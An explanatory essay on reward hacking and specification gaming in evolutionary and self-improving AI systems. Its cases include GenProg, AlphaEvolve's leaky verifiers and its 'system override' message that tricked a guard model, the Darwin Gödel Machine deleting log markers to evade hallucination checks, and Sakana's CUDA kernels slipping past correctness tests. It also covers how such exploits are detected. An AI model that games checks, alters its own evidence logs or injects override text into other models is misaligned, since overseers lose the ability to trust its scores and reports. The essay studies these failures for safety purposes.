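Suppose one agent buys the world for 10, makes a useful move, and sells it for 15 to a second agent, which finishes the puzzle and collects 20. Each makes 5. To profit without doing any work, an agent would have to buy the world, say for 15, and sell it for more to another agent, even though the puzzle was no closer to being solved. Agents that overpay like this lose money, and Hayek removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

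Baum and Durdanovic tested these principles by violating them. When they let agents create money in various ways, the system learned to exploit each of them without solving the hard problems. In another test, they picked the winning bidder at random, with higher bids more likely to win. The main task was to copy a stack of coloured blocks. This version never copied more than six blocks, even with a hand-written function that counted how many were already right. With the principles intact, the system learned to copy almost any stack of 200 blocks.

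These controls are unusually good evidence, because the researchers changed one principle at a time and measured how much worse the system did. The researchers also did not need to read the agents' code, because ownership and payment work the same way whatever the code looks like. One early version of Hayek, which worked badly, used a language that Baum and Durdanovic call "incomprehensible to humans". However, the principles only stop agents from taking credit from one another. If a faulty puzzle program paid out for an unsolved puzzle, the auctions would reward whichever agents triggered the payment.

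### Perfect scores from broken programs

Genetic programming alters and recombines programs, scores the results, and keeps the best. GenProg used this method to repair faulty software, using a set of tests to score the candidates. One faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

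In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and all the other candidates. The researchers became suspicious when many perfect solutions appeared at once. They inspected the programs and found them still clearly broken.

Reading the code helped here, but only after the scores had given the researchers a reason to look. Most of the programs with perfect scores had neither earned them nor cheated to get them. Someone who read every line of one might have found an ordinary broken program, with no sign of why it had scored so well.

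Both stories come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes that Joel Lehman and colleagues compiled. The repairs are fairly easy to imagine. A test could check that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the original, and the correct answers could be stored where the candidates can't write. The second repair resembles Lenat's protected level.

### Leaky verifiers in mathematics

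AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model instead of random alterations to rewrite some of the better programs found so far. A separate program called a verifier scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues report trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observing a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

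Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the corners in almost the same spot. The team then made the verifier divide each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowding corners together increased the penalty. After this change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none in which every corner had four.

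The team took a similar approach to a puzzle about the largest sofa that can get round the corners of a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path for the sofa as a series of positions. A verifier that checked only those positions could miss a sofa passing through a wall between them. The team's verifier therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout, so the score could be too low but not too high. AlphaEvolve still found a three-dimensional sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

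These repairs were structural, at least within each problem, because they removed the advantage of a whole family of tricks. But each problem needed its own repair from someone who understood the mathematics. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, for example, the team had to require the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube so that AlphaEvolve could not exploit rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders.

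Georgiev and colleagues mostly judged the mathematical objects, not the programs that found them. AlphaEvolve usually wrote programs that searched for a solution, and the team writes that these programs are not easy to interpret. Reading them all would also take much more work than checking one object, such as a shape for the moving sofa problem. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from the language model, and each may run to hundreds of lines. For example, 5,000 programs of 200 lines each would come to a million lines of code.

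In one experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs exploited another language model. The task was to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 points for a correct answer and could give up 10 points to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found ways of phrasing questions that made the oracle repeat the function in its reply, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could do this.

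The team fixed the leak by restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes", so no question could extract more than one binary answer. The oracle still gave wrong answers to difficult questions.

In a second experiment, it is harder to say where cheating begins. AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, again played by cheap language models, to find the door that hid a prize of $110. It soon found a logically perfect strategy, but this earned only $83 on average because the questions confused the guards. Clearer wording raised the average to $93 and then $94. AlphaEvolve eventually got the full $110 by telling the guard that a system override was in force and that it must now tell the truth.

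The early rewording was reasonable and the final message broke the rules of the puzzle, but both raised the same score. The final message was in plain English, so anyone who read it would have recognised the trick at once, whereas a chart of the average winnings would have shown only steady progress.

### An agent that changed its own log

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to Eurisko, because it edits the program that does the editing. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. The agent changes its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Any version that can still edit code joins an archive from which later versions can branch. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this process raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, from 20% to 50%.

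The agents tended to write out results of tests they had never run, so Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the score, with a maximum of 2, measured how well an agent avoided this. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the log. If the same markers appeared in text the language model had written itself, the scoring code counted that text as an imitation of a tool result.

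In a run of 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 legitimately, partly by deleting invented results from its output. Another scored the full 2.0 after only two changes. It removed the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate and the scoring code had none to find, so the model could still invent results without the scoring code detecting them.

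Zhang and colleagues print the code change, which looks like tidying up. The new code records each tool call in a neater form, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who had seen only the agent's code might well have approved the change as an improvement, though one who knew how the scoring worked would have spotted the problem immediately.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account from the company that worked on the project with university researchers, credits the discovery to the archive, whose traceable record of every change let the team catch the cheating quickly. This is the best evidence from recent systems that readable changes help. But a perfect score after two changes was also a fairly obvious warning sign, and neither account makes clear whether the team first noticed the cheating from the score or from the record of changes. The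 run was small enough for people to read every change, since each round produced only one new version.

The team had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents. Zhang and colleagues write that the agents cheated more often when they could see these functions, but don't give the rates. The agents also couldn't edit the outer program that chose which versions to develop further, but they could edit the code that produced the evidence for the score. Lenat's protected level would have had the same gap if it covered the calculation of Worth but not the names of discoverers.

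Zhang and colleagues reported no repair that made this exploit impossible. They suggest that future work could add a part of the system that the agents can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. That part would also have to write the log.

### Speedups that outsiders checked

Sakana AI had a more embarrassing experience with its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and kept the fastest ones that gave correct results. Lange, Prasad and colleagues presented the system on 20 February 2025 in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, and the company advertised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

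Users began testing the published kernels almost immediately. *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one of them measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, noticed that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results, which he thought should have made the company stop and think. By 22 February, in a statement copied on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana had thanked a reader for identifying the problem. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

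Outsiders exposed the exploit in about two days by running the kernels as well as examining them. They needed published code and a reason to distrust it. Sakana's own staff had the same code and more time, but they may have been less inclined to doubt a good result, much as Lenat took H59's high Worth for good news.

The company then looked harder at KernelBench, the collection of tasks it had used. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a new version of their system on 200 of its tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. After they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. If the averages are ordinary means, a single fake speedup of 100 times would add about

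$$\frac{100-1.49}{200}\approx 0.49,$$

so three or four of them could account for the whole difference.

Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several kinds of input and starting conditions. This fix is partly structural, since a kernel that works only for one set of inputs will fail, but a kernel could still exploit something that none of the new tests vary.

Some loopholes were also in the tasks themselves rather than in the checking code. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a KernelBench task that performs a large matrix multiplication, reduces each row of the result to one number, and then subtracts the row's average. The average of one number is the number itself, so the answer is always zero. Language models frequently exploited this by writing kernels that skipped the multiplication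 and filled the output with zeros.

These kernels give the right answer for every input. Whether they count as cheating depends on whether the task was to compute this formula or to speed up matrix multiplication, and readers can't tell which from the code. The researchers dropped the task, along with another that had a similar shortcut.

### How often reviewers catch exploits

The same 2026 study argues that a detector built from known tricks will miss new ones, and uses a physical limit instead. For example, if a kernel has to read 3 billion bytes and the chip can read at most 3 trillion bytes a second, the job must take at least a thousandth of a second. The detector flags any kernel that finishes more than 10% faster than the limit, because it has probably skipped some of the work, and no one needs to know which trick it used.

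This catches implausible results with very little effort. It misses an inefficient kernel that skips half the work and still takes longer than the limit, so the researchers also had a language model review the code against a description of the work a correct kernel must do. They noticed that once an exploit appeared in one attempt, later attempts on the same task tended to repeat it. If an exploit first appears in the fifth of 40 attempts and all the later ones copy it, 36 attempts will be gamed, but a reviewer who catches the first can prevent the other 35.

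Measured detection rates are hard to find. Lange and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of kernels. The models were right 82% of the time about whether the code would compile, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors. Half the kernels in each test were faulty, so guessing would have scored 50%. Each test had only 30 kernels, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%.

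These were also ordinary mistakes, not exploits that a search had selected because they passed the tests. Even if the reviewers did equally well on exploits, false alarms would be a problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 kernels are gamed and a reviewer classifies 80% of both gamed and legitimate kernels correctly. The reviewer will catch 40 gamed kernels, miss 10, and wrongly flag 190 legitimate ones, so only about one in six flagged kernels will actually be gamed.

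No one seems to have measured how often human reviewers find score exploitation in evolved code. The closest figure comes from the experiment on nuclear-industry expert systems, in which people working by hand found about a third of the planted faults.

Other groups have built automatic detectors for realistic programming tasks. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes one called HackDetector and reports that leading models exploit the evaluation code even when an honest solution is possible. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* instead analyses thousands of runs in which agents tried to improve an easily computed score, and compares the results with a separate set of realistic tasks that the agents could not see. If the score rises but performance on the hidden tasks does not, something is wrong, even if nobody can find the problem in the code.

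Poolside, a company that trains coding models, caught an exploit in much the same way, although its system was a neural network. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the model's score on one benchmark rose by 20% over a weekend, to a level that would have put it ahead of much larger models. Staff suspected cheating on Monday morning because its scores on other benchmarks had not risen to match, so they didn't need to read the network's weights to notice a problem. They found and fixed the cause easily, but the account also describes another exploit, in which a model searched the web for the answers.

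### Exploits that nobody noticed

In most of the cases with a known first sign, that sign was a score or a measurement.

| System | Who noticed | First sign | Time to notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier systems | Researchers in the field | Poor performance | Not reported | Structural: reward accuracy |
| GenProg, stored answers | The researchers | Many perfect scores at once | Not reported | Not reported |
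| AlphaEvolve's oracle | The researchers | Not reported | Not reported | Structural: one-word answers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers | A perfect score or the record of changes | "Quickly" | None reported for this exploit |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Outside users | Kernels that ran slowly when tested | About two days | New benchmark with more varied tests |

This might mean that exploits are usually easy to notice, or only that the others are still undetected. Suppose a set of systems produces 100 exploits, 20 with absurd scores and 80 with modest improvements. If people catch and report 90% of the absurd ones and 10% of the modest ones, they will report 18 and 8. Readers of these reports will conclude that about 70% of exploits produce absurd scores, when the true figure is 20%, and will have no way of knowing about the 74 undetected exploits.

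Published collections add a second layer of selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents a set of "greatest hits" chosen from 90 anecdotes submitted after a call on mailing lists. To submit an exploit, a researcher had to notice it, understand it, think it worth telling and be willing to admit to it. Funny, fully explained exploits then had the best chance of being chosen. The collection is good evidence that such exploits happen in many kinds of system, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen or what share people catch.

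Rechecking old results with a better test avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't require anyone to have been suspicious at the time. When Lange and colleagues excluded the flawed tasks, more than three-quarters of the apparent improvement over PyTorch disappeared. Their recheck covered only the loopholes known by then, so some of the remaining improvement may also be false.
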